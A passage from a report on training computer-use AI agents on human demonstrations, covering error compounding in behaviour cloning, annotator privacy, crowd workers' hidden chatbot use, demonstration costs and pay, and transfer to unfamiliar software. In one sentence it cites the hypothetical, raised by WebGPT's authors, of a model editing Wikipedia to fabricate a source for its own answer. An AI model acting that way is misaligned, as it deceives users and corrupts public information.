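ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε × H(H + 1)/2.

The worst-case number of spoiled steps grows roughly with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell's bound is looser, at εH² for an error rate ε and H steps. Mind2Web's sessions average about 7 steps and AgentNet's about 19. With an error rate of 1%, the worst case is 0.28 spoiled steps for the shorter task and 1.9 for the longer one. The longer task has less than three times as many steps but almost seven times as many spoiled steps in the worst case.

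A clone that can recover from errors does much better. If it needs at most k steps to get back on track after any error, it loses roughly ε × H × k steps in total, which grows only in proportion to the task's length. With k = 3, the 19-step task loses about 0.6 steps instead of 1.9. Foster and colleagues' more optimistic results, described earlier, concern how many demonstrations a clone needs to become reliable on the demonstrator's path. They do not provide a way for it to learn what to do after leaving that path.

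Models cannot learn recovery from flawless demonstrations either, because these contain no pages where something has gone wrong. In Mind2Web, an extreme case, sessions contain so few pop-ups and detours that a model trained only on them might first encounter a cookie banner while working for a user. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that such interruptions are a significant part of the real web and leave them to future research.

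Wang and colleagues kept the annotators' mistakes in AgentNet for this reason. Imagine that an annotator types "Saturday" into a booking form, notices the mistake, deletes it and types "Friday". Behaviour cloning would normally copy the mistake too, but in AgentNet the reflector marks the wrong step and training skips it. In terms of the loss given earlier, this amounts to

L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(aₜ | I, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

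where mₜ is 0 for a step marked as wrong or redundant and 1 for every other step. The mistake stays in the history that the model sees at later steps. The model does not learn to type "Saturday", but it does learn to delete "Saturday" when the form already contains it, with a trace that explains why.

The method depends on the reflector's judgment. If Claude overlooks the mistake, "Saturday" still counts as a correct action. If Claude marks an unusual but valid shortcut as wrong, the model never learns it.

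Some ability to recover from mistakes carries over to new tasks. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which their model had to install a Chrome extension from a folder on the desktop. It opened the right settings page but left it for the Chrome Web Store and then a Google sign-in page. It identified signing in as unnecessary and returned to the settings page six actions after leaving it. This time it found the switch for developer mode, which allows installation from a folder.

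The model still had trouble recovering from failed actions. When a click had no effect, it sometimes repeated the click indefinitely. It was also very sensitive to small differences in the starting conditions. The version based on Qwen2-VL-7B solved 20.1% of the OSWorld tasks in a single attempt and 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts, even though it always chose its most probable action and only details such as the system date varied at the start.

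MolmoWeb also tended to repeat itself, and a little randomness helped. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, it scored 61.4% when it always took the most probable action and 68.5% when it sampled among the most likely ones. A low temperature helped in the chess experiments, but if an agent has not learned to recover, a low temperature can remove the random variation that would get it out of a loop.

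### Consent and privacy

Because the AgentNet Tool records activity on people's own computers, it could easily capture their messages, passwords or bank details. Annotators sign a consent form that describes what the tool collects and forbids them to record private information. Nothing leaves the computer until the annotator uploads it, and they can review the video, actions and accessibility trees first.

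After the upload, a member of the project team reviews the session. GPT-4o also reads a text version, with the task description and each step, and rates its sensitivity as none, low, medium or high. The model relies heavily on keywords, so it sometimes rates a session "high" because a password field appeared on screen, even though the annotator left it blank. Human reviewers catch these false alarms, but they are slower and do not always agree. Wang and colleagues reject any session that contains private information.

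They also accept that informed consent skews the data, since people who understand the risks and decline are missing from it. Someone who works with medical records or clients' accounts has more reason to refuse than a student with little private data on their computer, so the data probably contains less work with sensitive records.

Deng and colleagues avoided most of the privacy problem by having annotators work in a remote sandbox (an isolated computer environment) with anonymous accounts. Gupta and colleagues told the language models that proposed tasks for MolmoWeb not to include logins, names, addresses or card details. These precautions are sensible, but they leave a model with few examples of signing in or paying. Both are common steps in real errands, and mistakes in them can be expensive.

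### Annotators who use language models

Annotators may also use a chatbot for some of their work without disclosing it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested for this on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They paid 44 workers to write 46 summaries of medical abstracts, logged their keystrokes and trained a classifier to recognise ChatGPT's summaries of the same texts. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries.

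The keystrokes supported this estimate. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier judged them all to be human. Thirteen others included pasting but shared little text with the original abstract, so the workers had evidently pasted from elsewhere. The classifier attributed ten of those to a model.

Mind2Web recruited its annotators from Mechanical Turk at about the same time. The chatbots of early 2023 were well suited to writing summaries but could not click through a website in Mind2Web's recording tool, so this doesn't mean that a third of Mind2Web is fake. Chatbots could more easily have helped with the task proposals.

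Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran a second experiment, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), with the same summarising job on Prolific, a platform that specialises in research participants. Without restrictions, the estimated rate of language model use was again about 30%. Asking workers directly not to use a model, and showing them the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text, reduced the rate from 27.6% to 15.9%.

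Such measures have drawbacks. Workers asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the essential keywords. Blocking copy and paste makes cheating harder, but also removes one of the best ways to detect it. Asking afterwards is not much use either, since only 11 of the 31 workers with the clearest signs of model use admitted it.

Later estimates of model use vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025 and looked for signs of model use, such as pasted answers. They suspected it in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers could not be certain who had used a model, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

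The best evidence so far comes from direct observation. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions. 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. The 1% figure could be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the study could not observe. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly.

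For a company that buys demonstrations, concentration may matter more than the average rate of cheating. In a dataset like WebGPT's, where a few people did much of the work, a single prolific annotator who relies on a model could leave a large part of the data produced by a model instead of a person, even though cheating is rare overall. Sehgal and colleagues also found that assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, which is a concern for recording work.

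A worker's approval record offers little protection. Deng and colleagues hired only workers with at least 1,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 98%. Xu and Malkin also required more than 98%, and still found the very high rate on Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, researchers approved 99.6% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT and 99.7% of the others. They also paid for all 60 submissions in which the worker had clearly broken a rule against AI. Deng and colleagues' training and test demonstrations were probably a better filter, because workers had to show they could use the tool.

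AgentNet depended less on such platforms. Prolific supplied 294 of its 634 annotators but only about 5% of its accepted sessions, and students and annotation companies supplied the rest. But professional annotators may also use AI to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors who help improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing so.

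All of these measurements come from surveys, summaries and similar work, and none of them measures how many recorded computer sessions come from a model. An annotator could ask a chatbot on a phone which menu to open, and the record would contain only human clicks. An annotator can now also delegate the clicks to a browser agent. When Xu and Malkin gave their survey to agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer questions meant for people, but that reason for refusing doesn't apply to a task such as booking a table.

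The raw event log may be the best evidence of whether a person or a software agent performed the session. In the invented example, the pointer took 48 small movements to reach the title box, and the four letters arrived one at a time over 0.7 seconds. An agent that controls the browser through software may produce a click with no movement before it, or a whole word at once. A determined cheat could imitate human timing, but most people who cut corners probably wouldn't bother. The state-action pairs used for training omit this detail, so a buyer who wants to check a session's origin later needs to keep the original recording.

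## What a demonstration costs

An annotator's wage is only part of the price of a demonstration, because the buyer also pays for rejected sessions, reviewers and any model-written reasoning. The cost C of one accepted trajectory is

C = (w × h) / a + r + p,

where w is the hourly wage, h the hours per attempt, a the share of attempts that pass review, r the cost of review per accepted trajectory and p the cost of processing, such as adding reasoning traces. Dividing by a spreads the wages for rejected sessions over the accepted ones. WebCPM's inspectors threw out 25% of its sessions, for example, so each session they kept carried the wages for 1.33 attempts.

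Other costs are roughly fixed, however many sessions the annotators record. Someone has to develop or adapt the recording software, write instructions, and recruit and train annotators. If these fixed costs come to F, a dataset of N trajectories costs F + N × C.

Websites also change, so a buyer may re-record a share s of the dataset each year and pay another s × N × C each time. The right value of s is hard to know because an outdated recording can still be useful. A model trained only on last year's version of a booking page has still learned how to pick a date from a calendar, so the data probably ages more slowly than the websites do.

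### AgentNet's accounts

Wang and colleagues published the main costs of AgentNet, a dataset of human demonstrations. Annotating 22,000 tasks took six months and cost about $20,000, at roughly ten tasks an hour. Claude generated the reasoning traces, which cost about $0.60 a task. The total was about $32,000, or $1.45 a task, and over a third of it went to the reasoning traces.

At ten tasks an hour, 22,000 tasks take 2,200 hours, so $20,000 works out to about $9 an hour, or $0.91 a task. Adding $0.60 gives $1.51, slightly above $1.45 because the published figures are rounded. The true wage may have been higher. Moonshot AI, a partner in the project, annotated the Ubuntu sessions and allowed the team to release 5,000 of them. If the $20,000 covered only the other 17,000 or so sessions, the wage was nearly $12 an hour.

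Few sessions seem to have failed verification. Annotators had uploaded 24,095 before that stage and the final dataset has 22,625, which puts a at about 0.94. The accounts give no separate figures for the reviewers who checked every task or for developing the AgentNet Tool. A two-minute review at the same pay would have added about $0.30 a session. Wang and colleagues built the tool partly from existing open-source programs and have released it, so the next team can start with a lower F.

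The cost of recruiting per session depends on how many sessions each annotator records. One annotation company supplied 30 people who uploaded 5,000 sessions, an average of 167 each. The 294 annotators from Prolific uploaded about four each, which is less than half an hour of work at AgentNet's average speed. If installing the tool, reading the consent form and learning the rules takes an hour, that adds 6% to the working time of the company's annotators but more than triples the working time of those from Prolific.

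AgentNet's price is also for fairly ordinary tasks. According to a GPT-4o analysis, only 12.9% of them involve professional knowledge. Wang and colleagues let annotators choose from about 200 popular programs and websites, since not everyone knew the specialist ones. They acknowledge that annotators may not have known the most effective way to do a task, such as with keyboard shortcuts or a script. A buyer who needs a particular task done well in a particular program will probably pay more.

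### Longer tasks and more skilled people

The table compares AgentNet with two illustrations. One is a 15-minute session, the average length of a WebGPT demonstration, at an assumed $20 an hour. The other is a five-hour task by a professional at an assumed $100 an hour. Both illustrations assume that 80% of attempts pass review and that reviewers earn the same as annotators. A review takes six minutes for the short session and an hour for the long one. Processing costs are proportional to session length, at AgentNet's rate of $0.60 for six minutes.

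| | AgentNet | 15-minute session (illustration) | Five-hour professional task (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | about $9 | $20 | $100 |
| Pay per accepted session | $0.91 | $6.25 | $625 |
| Review | not listed | $2.00 | $100 |
| Processing | $0.60 | $1.50 | $30 |
| Total | $1.51 | $9.75 | $755 |

The five-hour task costs 500 times as much as an AgentNet session because it takes 50 times as long and the professional's wage is 11 times as high. Processing is a much smaller share of the cost, with machine output making up 4% of the total, compared with 40% for the AgentNet session in the table.

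The length of a recording can be a poor guide to the labour behind it. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) had professional annotators design pairs of similar desktop tasks and record themselves doing both, to test judge models (models that decide whether a trajectory completed its task). The 850 recordings total 166 hours of video and average just under 12 minutes each. Annotation took four hours per recording, presumably because annotators had to invent each task, prepare files and practise. Reviews took another 3.15 hours.

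The whole job took 6,077.5 hours, about three times the original estimate of 1,960, because calibrating the reviews led to extra rounds. Only 523 of the 850 recordings counted as valid demonstrations of their own instructions. Lù and colleagues could still use the others, because they paired every recording with its twin's instruction to create examples of failure. For a buyer who wanted only demonstrations, though, the acceptance rate a would be 0.62. At an assumed $20 an hour, and leaving out a review stage that only classified mistakes, the formula gives $130 for annotation and $94 for review, or $224 per accepted session. That is about 150 times AgentNet's price per task.

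A simpler estimate comes from *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that have to organise and present what they find. Judging by its editing logs, a person would probably need about three hours per task. At $15 an hour, one attempt at each of 110 tasks would cost $4,950, or $45 a task, before platform fees.

### Pay rates in 2025 and 2026

The assumed wages of $20 and $100 are realistic, although actual pay varies widely. At the lower end, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, found a median of $15 an hour among 160 data workers in the United States.

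Mercor, a start-up that hires professionals to produce training data for AI companies, pays much more on average. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, put the average at $95 an hour in September 2025 and said that rivals such as Scale AI and Surge AI paid about $30, according to Business Insider. The $30 figure is a competitor's estimate, so it may well be too low. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor's website listed its average as $86.

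Some specialists earn more. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) reports that a Mercor listing offered experienced financial advisers $90 to $150 an hour. The highest figure is in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), and it is clearly not typical.

With pay of $15 to $30 an hour, the 15-minute session costs about $8 to $14. With pay of $86 to $150 an hour, the five-hour professional task costs about $650 to $1,120. These ranges are rough because most of the reported rates are for jobs such as grading a model's answers or writing the grading rubrics, and recording a session may pay differently. A buyer who goes through a company like Mercor also has to cover that company's costs and profit.

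High hourly pay doesn't necessarily mean a high income. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That comes to about $133 per contractor per day, or roughly an hour and a half at $86 an hour. Some contractors work full-time, so many others must earn much less than that.

### Is human data too expensive?

*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song et al., 2025) uses AgentNet's costs to argue that manual annotation cannot scale. It estimates that collecting the millions of trajectories needed for robust generalisation would cost "well over half a million dollars", which it presents as difficult even for well-funded labs. But at its own figure of $1.45 a task, even one million trajectories would cost $1.45 million.

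But even the corrected figure is small for a large AI company. A million sessions at AgentNet's price would cost less than half of what Mercor pays its contractors in a day. The price would also stay low if annotators earned more. An AgentNet session, including reasoning traces, would cost about $2.20 at $15 an hour and about $3.80 at $30. A university lab might struggle to find a few million dollars, but Song and colleagues are wrong to suggest that money would be a serious obstacle for a well-funded company.

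Model-generated data is cheaper still, but the gap varies by type of data. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates that a human comparison of two chatbot answers costs $1.30 to $1.55 in labour, while a model can produce both the conversation and the judgment for one to two cents. An AgentNet session thus costs about as much as one human comparison. A generated trajectory costs $0.27 to $0.60 in the projects that *AgentSynth* (2025) compares, so an AgentNet session was only about two to five times as expensive. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) has since reduced the cost of a generated trajectory to $0.04.

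*AgentSynth* gives a far higher cost for human data, $4 to $425 per task, but bases it on the time taken to build benchmark tasks and on assumed wages. Each task took between 2 and 17 hours to build, and the assumed pay runs from $2 to $25 an hour. Building a benchmark task usually takes longer than recording one person doing a task, because the builders also have to set up the starting conditions and write a program to check the result. The range is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a demonstration.

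For short everyday tasks, elapsed time limits collection more than money does. At AgentNet's pace of 22,000 tasks in six months, a million would take about 23 years. Two people working full-time could have recorded AgentNet's 2,200 hours in about six months, but the team also had to recruit 634 part-time workers, teach them the tool and check their uploads. A small collection can be much faster. The developers of the agent PC Agent-E collected its human demonstrations in one day.

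Recording a million tasks at ten an hour would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 people working full-time for a year. A large company could easily hire 50 people, but it would be harder to think of a million tasks different enough to be worth recording, and then to review the recordings. Even at two minutes each, the reviews would take over 33,000 hours.

For specialist work, the buyer also has to find people who can do it. *OSWorld-Pro* required a university degree and at least six months' experience annotating computer-use data. Candidates also had to pass tests of English, Linux and the annotation process, and tasks involving code went to a separate group of technical annotators. The project had 25 annotators and reviewers from five countries. They spent over 5,000 hours labelling the steps of 305 model-generated trajectories, which is more than 16 hours per trajectory. Even if all 25 had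 worked full-time, the job would have taken at least five weeks.

The usual complaint about cost is much more convincing for expert tasks. A dataset as large as AgentNet, but consisting of five-hour professional tasks at an illustrative price of $755 each, would cost about $16.6 million. Replacing a fifth of it would cost another $3.3 million a year, compared with about $6,400 a year to replace a fifth of AgentNet. A company might avoid much of the wage bill by logging its employees' ordinary work, which it already pays for.

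### What the work costs the annotators

The formula counts only the hours a buyer pays for. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 66% of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week, which at $15 an hour comes to $435. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce the effective wage to about $13.60, and eight would reduce it to about $11.75. The report also lists unpaid training among the reasons workers struggle to make ends meet.

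The survey covers data workers in general, not only people who record demonstrations. Its 160 respondents may not be typical either, since workers with complaints may be more likely to answer a union's survey. Still, the low incomes are hard to dismiss, as a quarter of the respondents relied on public assistance and only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

Poor working conditions can also damage the data. Of the respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Some workers are given an estimated time for each task, and more than half of them felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. An annotator who has to record a booking in three minutes is more likely to pick the wrong date and leave it uncorrected.

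The method of payment determines who bears the cost of rejected work. OpenAI paid WebGPT's annotators by the hour, so it bore the cost of their failed attempts. If a buyer pays only for accepted sessions, the annotator bears that cost. At an acceptance rate of 80%, an annotator who earns $5 for each accepted 15-minute session makes $16 an hour instead of $20.

Contractors also have little protection when a buyer changes its plans. In November 2025, Mercor ended Musen, a labelling project for Meta that employed about 5,000 people at its peak, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. Workers had expected it to last until at least 2026. Mercor then invited them to join a very similar project called Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. Three workers told Business Insider that $16 was particularly low, and some contractors had earned up to $60 an hour on other Mercor projects. One worker said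 they had wanted to boycott the new project but couldn't afford to.

Some contractors who spoke to Advisor Perspectives called Mercor's pay excellent. Mercor defended the move to Nova by telling workers that it would bring "greater earning stability and consistent access to work" (Ngo, 2025, *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). According to Futurism, the offer email mentioned steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours. Steadier work could be worth a lower rate to someone who often has to wait for tasks. But a person who had worked 30 hours a week at $21 an hour would need to work more than 39 hours a week at $16 to earn the same.

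## Why the data covers only the tools people used

A company with unlimited money for annotators would still get recordings only of what those annotators did. The recordings would leave out actions that the recording tool cannot capture, programs that no annotator opened, and nearly all combinations of programs. How much this matters depends on how well a model can apply what it learned on one tool to another. Evidence suggests that basic skills such as clicking and searching carry over well, while knowledge of specialist software does not.

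### Missing and rare actions

WebGPT's browser could not fill in forms, so none of its demonstrations could show someone booking a table, however many were recorded. This limit also made the system safer. Nakano and colleagues point out that a model with access to forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. They considered the risk of harmful side effects very low with WebGPT's few commands.

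Later recording tools cover more actions but still work from a fixed list. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) introduced AndroidControl, a dataset of 15,283 demonstrations on Android phones. Annotators operated the phone through a web app that offered eight actions, including tapping, scrolling, typing and opening an app. The web app had no pinch gesture, so the demonstrations cannot teach a model to zoom in on a map with two fingers.

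An action can also be on the list but hardly ever occur. Wang and colleagues found that middle clicks made up 0.01% of the actions on Windows in AgentNet, and even less on macOS and Ubuntu. Based on the number of Windows tasks and their average length, that is about two dozen middle clicks, compared with about 140,000 ordinary clicks. With so few examples, a model is unlikely to learn that the middle button rotates the view in the 3D program Blender.

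Dragging made up 2% to 4% of the actions in AgentNet, but it is rare in web tasks, which dominated earlier training data. Nayak, Jian and colleagues (2025) suggest in *UI-Vision* that this rarity explains why agents did poorly on drags in their test covering 83 desktop programs. The best agent placed 19.7% of its clicks correctly but only 3.1% of its drags. However, a drag counted as correct only if both its start and its end were right. An agent with a 19.7% chance of hitting each point would hit both about 3.9% of the time, so the rarity of drags in the training data may explain little of the difference. ShowUI, another agent in the test, never produced a drag, which is a clearer sign of a gap in its training.

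### Programs and combinations nobody recorded

Researchers usually start with popular software. Deng and colleagues chose Mind2Web's websites by their popularity in the United States, so most are in English. Wang and colleagues also began with a list of popular programs and websites, and nearly half of AgentNet involves web applications. Li and colleagues let annotators use any app they liked. To vary the tasks further, the annotators spent the last four months playing invented characters with different jobs, families and weekend plans. In a year, 20 annotators covered 833 apps, including some regional and less popular ones, but this is a tiny share of the apps a phone can run.

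To estimate what full coverage would take, suppose a buyer wants ten human demonstrations for each of 16,000 APIs, as many APIs as model-written datasets already cover. At AgentNet's pace of ten an hour, the 160,000 demonstrations would take 16,000 hours, or eight people working full-time for a year. At AgentNet's price of $1.45 each, they would cost about $232,000. The real cost would be higher because annotators would constantly have to learn unfamiliar APIs, but a large company could afford it.

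Combinations are far more numerous. A set of n tools forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 16,000 APIs form

16,000 × 15,999 / 2 ≈ 128 million pairs.

Recording each pair of APIs once would take 12.8 million hours, or 6,400 people working full-time for a year. There are also about 683 billion combinations of three APIs. Most combinations are useless, since few tasks require both a weather forecast and a chemistry database. Even if only 1% of the pairs were useful, recording each once would take 128,000 hours, eight times as long as covering the individual APIs.

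Fortunately, a model that can use two tools separately can often use them together. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tested agents on tasks within one website and on tasks that involve several:

| Agent | One site | Several sites | One-site rate squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 65.7% | 55.2% | 43% |
| Codex | 67.2% | 52.1% | 45% |
| Agent using Gemma 4 31B | 38.2% | 13.5% | 15% |

All three agents did worse on tasks that involved several sites, but a task that spans two sites gives an agent more chances to fail even if switching between them is easy. If such a task were two independent one-site tasks, the success rate would be the one-site rate squared, which is shown in the last column. The agent using Gemma, a small open model from Google, came close to that rate, and the two stronger agents exceeded it. The comparison is rough because each part of a longer task may be easier than a complete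 one-site task. Still, there is no sign here that agents need a demonstration of every combination of sites.

### New websites in Mind2Web

Mind2Web provides the best early test of transfer to unfamiliar websites. Deng and colleagues trained models on 1,009 tasks from 73 websites and tested them in three ways. The first test used new tasks on websites that mostly appeared in the training data. The second used new websites on familiar subjects, such as travel and shopping. The third used websites from two subjects left out of training, information and services. The scores below, from 2023, are the share of steps for which a model chose both the right element and the right operation.

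| Test | Number of tasks | Best trained model | GPT-4 with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar websites | 252 | 52.0% | 36.2% |
| New websites on familiar subjects | 177 | 38.9% | 30.1% |
| New subjects | 912 | 39.6% | 26.4% |

The trained model did about 13 points worse on new websites, whether or not the subject was also new. Deng and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the variety of website designs. For example, booking a hotel and booking a dentist involve similar steps, but one site may have a calendar where the other has a drop-down list.

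Some of the drop may also come from harder test tasks. GPT-4 was not trained on Mind2Web and saw only three examples in its prompt, so the three test sets should have been about equally unfamiliar to it. Yet its score also fell, by 6 points on new websites and 10 on new subjects. The evidence is mixed, because GPT-4 attempted only 50 tasks from each set, and GPT-3.5 scored about the same on all three.

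The trained model got every step right in only 5.2% of tasks on familiar websites, 5.1% on new websites and 2.9% on new subjects. The test was strict, since it checked the model against recorded pages and counted a sensible alternative route as a failure.

Later agents do far better on live websites. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) lists a score of 88.2% for UI-TARS-2, a 2025 agent, on Online-Mind2Web, which checks whether an agent completes the whole task. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and UI-TARS-2 learned partly by reinforcement learning over many steps, not just by imitation. But its score shows that the low figures from 2023 were not a permanent limit.

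### How transfer changes with more demonstrations

Li and colleagues used AndroidControl to measure how much adding demonstrations helps on familiar and unfamiliar apps. They trained PaLM 2S, a Google language model that received each screen as a text list of its elements, on between 5 and 13,604 demonstrations. They tested it with annotators' instructions for whole tasks, such as setting an alarm for 6 am on Saturdays, and for individual steps, such as "set the hours to 6". The table gives the share of steps the model got right in 2024.

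| Demonstrations | Whole-task instruction, familiar apps | Whole-task instruction, new apps | Step instruction, familiar apps | Step instruction, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 25.7% | 55.7% | 56.9% |
| 100 | 43.3% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| 1,000 | 57.6% | 51.1% | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| 10,000 | 69.6% | 57.7% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| 13,604 | 70.8% | 58.5% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

Here "familiar apps" means a random sample of tasks like those in the training data. With up to 100 demonstrations, the model did about as well on new apps as on familiar ones, presumably because it was still learning things that apply to every app, such as the format of an action. With all 13,604 demonstrations, it did 12.3 points worse on new apps when given only the whole-task instruction. Instructions for single steps reduced the gap to 4.7 points, probably because finding the "hours" field is much the same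 in any clock app, while working out the steps requires some knowledge of the particular app.

Even so, most of the improvement from training carried over to apps that appeared in no training demonstration. Before training, PaLM 2S got 19.5% of steps right on a sample of familiar tasks with whole-task instructions. Training added about 51 percentage points on familiar apps. Assuming the same accuracy before training on new apps, it added about 39 points there, roughly three quarters as much.

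Li and colleagues also estimated how many demonstrations a reliable agent would need. They fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, N:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀ N,

where b is the number of points gained from ten times as much data. They aimed for 95% of steps, and also for 95% of five-step tasks, which requires 99% accuracy at each step because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent cannot recover from them.

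| Target | Familiar apps | New apps and tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of steps, with step instructions | 500,000 | 10 million |
| 95% of steps, with whole-task instructions | 1 million | 60 million |
| 95% of five-step tasks | 2 million | 150 million |

At AgentNet's price, 2 million demonstrations would cost $2.9 million and 150 million would cost about $218 million. Li and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations may not be enough to make an agent reliable on unfamiliar whole tasks.

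The estimates for new apps may even be too low for this model, because its gains on unfamiliar tasks were shrinking. Successive tenfold increases in demonstrations, from 10 to 10,000, added 11.9, 8.7 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 12.7, 14.3 and 12.0 on familiar ones. If each further tenfold increase added 6.8 points, reaching 95% on unfamiliar tasks would take about 3 billion demonstrations.

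These numbers depend heavily on the model, and a stronger one would start from a higher score and need fewer demonstrations. Once an agent has the basics, it can also learn without demonstrations. *Succeed or Learn Slowly* (2025) used AndroidControl only for initial training, then switched to reinforcement learning in AndroidWorld. AndroidWorld's apps and goals differ from AndroidControl's, but the benchmark checks whether the agent has succeeded, so a person no longer needs to demonstrate each app.

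### Transfer between operating systems

OpenCUA offers more encouraging evidence. Adding 20,000 sessions raised its score on OSWorld, an Ubuntu benchmark, from 9.8% to 18.5%, and 17,000 of those sessions came from Windows and macOS. The other 3,000 came from Ubuntu and probably produced some of the gain, so the increase overstates the effect of the Windows and macOS sessions.

A separate experiment varied the amount of data from one source at a time and averaged the results over three benchmarks, two of which used Windows or macOS. Increasing the Ubuntu sessions from 3,000 to 10,000 raised the average score by 72%, and increasing the Windows and macOS sessions from 3,000 to 14,000 raised it by 125%. Both kinds of data helped on all three benchmarks. Some of the benefit may be very general, since Wang and colleagues also found that adding ordinary text unrelated to operating a computer slightly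 improved their agent.

A gap between platforms remained. Models trained on Ubuntu did better on OSWorld, and models trained on Windows and macOS did better on the other two benchmarks. The gap was smaller on the Windows benchmark that includes several of the same programs as OSWorld. This suggests that knowledge of a program carries over from one operating system to another, even if its windows and menus look different. Nayak and colleagues found that models also sometimes confused platforms, such as Windows and iOS, and looked for a button where the other platform would have put it.

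Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* (October 2024) describes much narrower training. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access. Its researchers were surprised by how quickly the model learned to use other software. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, whose tasks include web browsing, spreadsheets and image editing. The next-best model of the same kind scored 7.7%, and people generally score 70% to 75%.

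Claude had to count pixels accurately to work out how far to move the pointer, so Anthropic considered it critical to teach this skill. The skill is useful in every program, which may help explain why training on a few programs was enough to get started. But in its account, Anthropic doesn't say whether the training used human demonstrations, and it doesn't compare Claude with a version trained on more programs. Claude also failed about 85% of the tasks and could not yet drag or zoom. The results show that a model can learn basic computer use from a few programs and apply it to others, but they don't show that those programs were enough to make Claude reliable.

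### Specialist software in 2026

Agents can now operate programs that nobody could have demonstrated for them. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) describes an agent that used a mouse and keyboard to operate four new programs, each built for a different computer-vision competition. The agent ran on Google's Gemini models and kept the same design throughout, with written instructions for each program. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) note that agents have surpassed people on some web and desktop tasks. An agent that completes a task once may still fail when it repeats it, so some failures are not caused by missing training data.

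Complicated, unfamiliar software is much harder for agents to use. *OSExpert* (2026) tested agents on interfaces they had not seen before and on actions that require fine control. No agent succeeded more than 10% of the time on either. The agents included an OpenAI preview model from 2025, so the newest models may do better, but the low scores suggest that agents need to learn more than clicking and typing.

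Tests on scientific programs show the effect of coverage more directly. In *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), Tencent's Hunyuan AI Data Team tested versions of an open model on 143 tasks in five programs, including ChimeraX, which displays molecules. Without further training, the model completed 14.0% of the tasks. Training on AgentNet's human demonstrations, which come mostly from popular software, raised this to 16.8% at best. Training on generated sessions that included scientific software raised it to 32.2%. The two trained models ran under different settings, so coverage may not account for the whole difference. Two of the five programs also contributed 18 of the 26 tasks that the second model gained over the original.

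Specialist software also tends to have crowded screens, which adds to the problem of missing knowledge. In UI-Vision, creative programs such as Blender averaged 112 labelled elements per screen, compared with about 63 for entertainment programs such as VLC Media Player. In 2025, the best agent found the right element 21.9% of the time in creative programs and 51.2% in entertainment programs.

Nayak and colleagues also had general-purpose models describe the next action in words and used a second model to find the right place on the screen. This raised GPT-4o's success rate on clicks from 4.4% to 26.7%. GPT-4o had often identified the right item to click but not its location. Training on any program with a crowded screen could improve a model's ability to locate items. It would help less with another error they observed, in which agents failed to interpret a symbol, such as the letter "F",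 that had a specific meaning in a particular program.

Coverage is therefore no longer a serious limit for ordinary clicking, typing and searching, but it still matters for rare actions and specialist software. Rare actions should be easier to cover than specialist software, provided the recording tool can represent them. At AgentNet's price, commissioning 10,000 short sessions that each require a middle click would cost $14,500.

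Several recent projects try to reduce the need for costly expert demonstrations of specialist software. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) uses a program's manual so that fewer demonstrations are needed, and *OSExpert* has an agent learn a program by exploring it. For *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that wrote 182 new programs in twelve categories for agents to train on. Training on these programs should make an agent better at handling unfamiliar screens, but it can't teach what a particular command does in ChimeraX.

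## How models generate tool-use and browsing data

A tool-use session has four parts: a task, a series of actions, the tool's replies and a judgment on whether the task is done. In a human demonstration, people usually supply everything except the replies, which come from working software. Since 2023, developers have used models to produce more and more of these parts. In one dataset from 2026, a model generates the screens, and no software runs.

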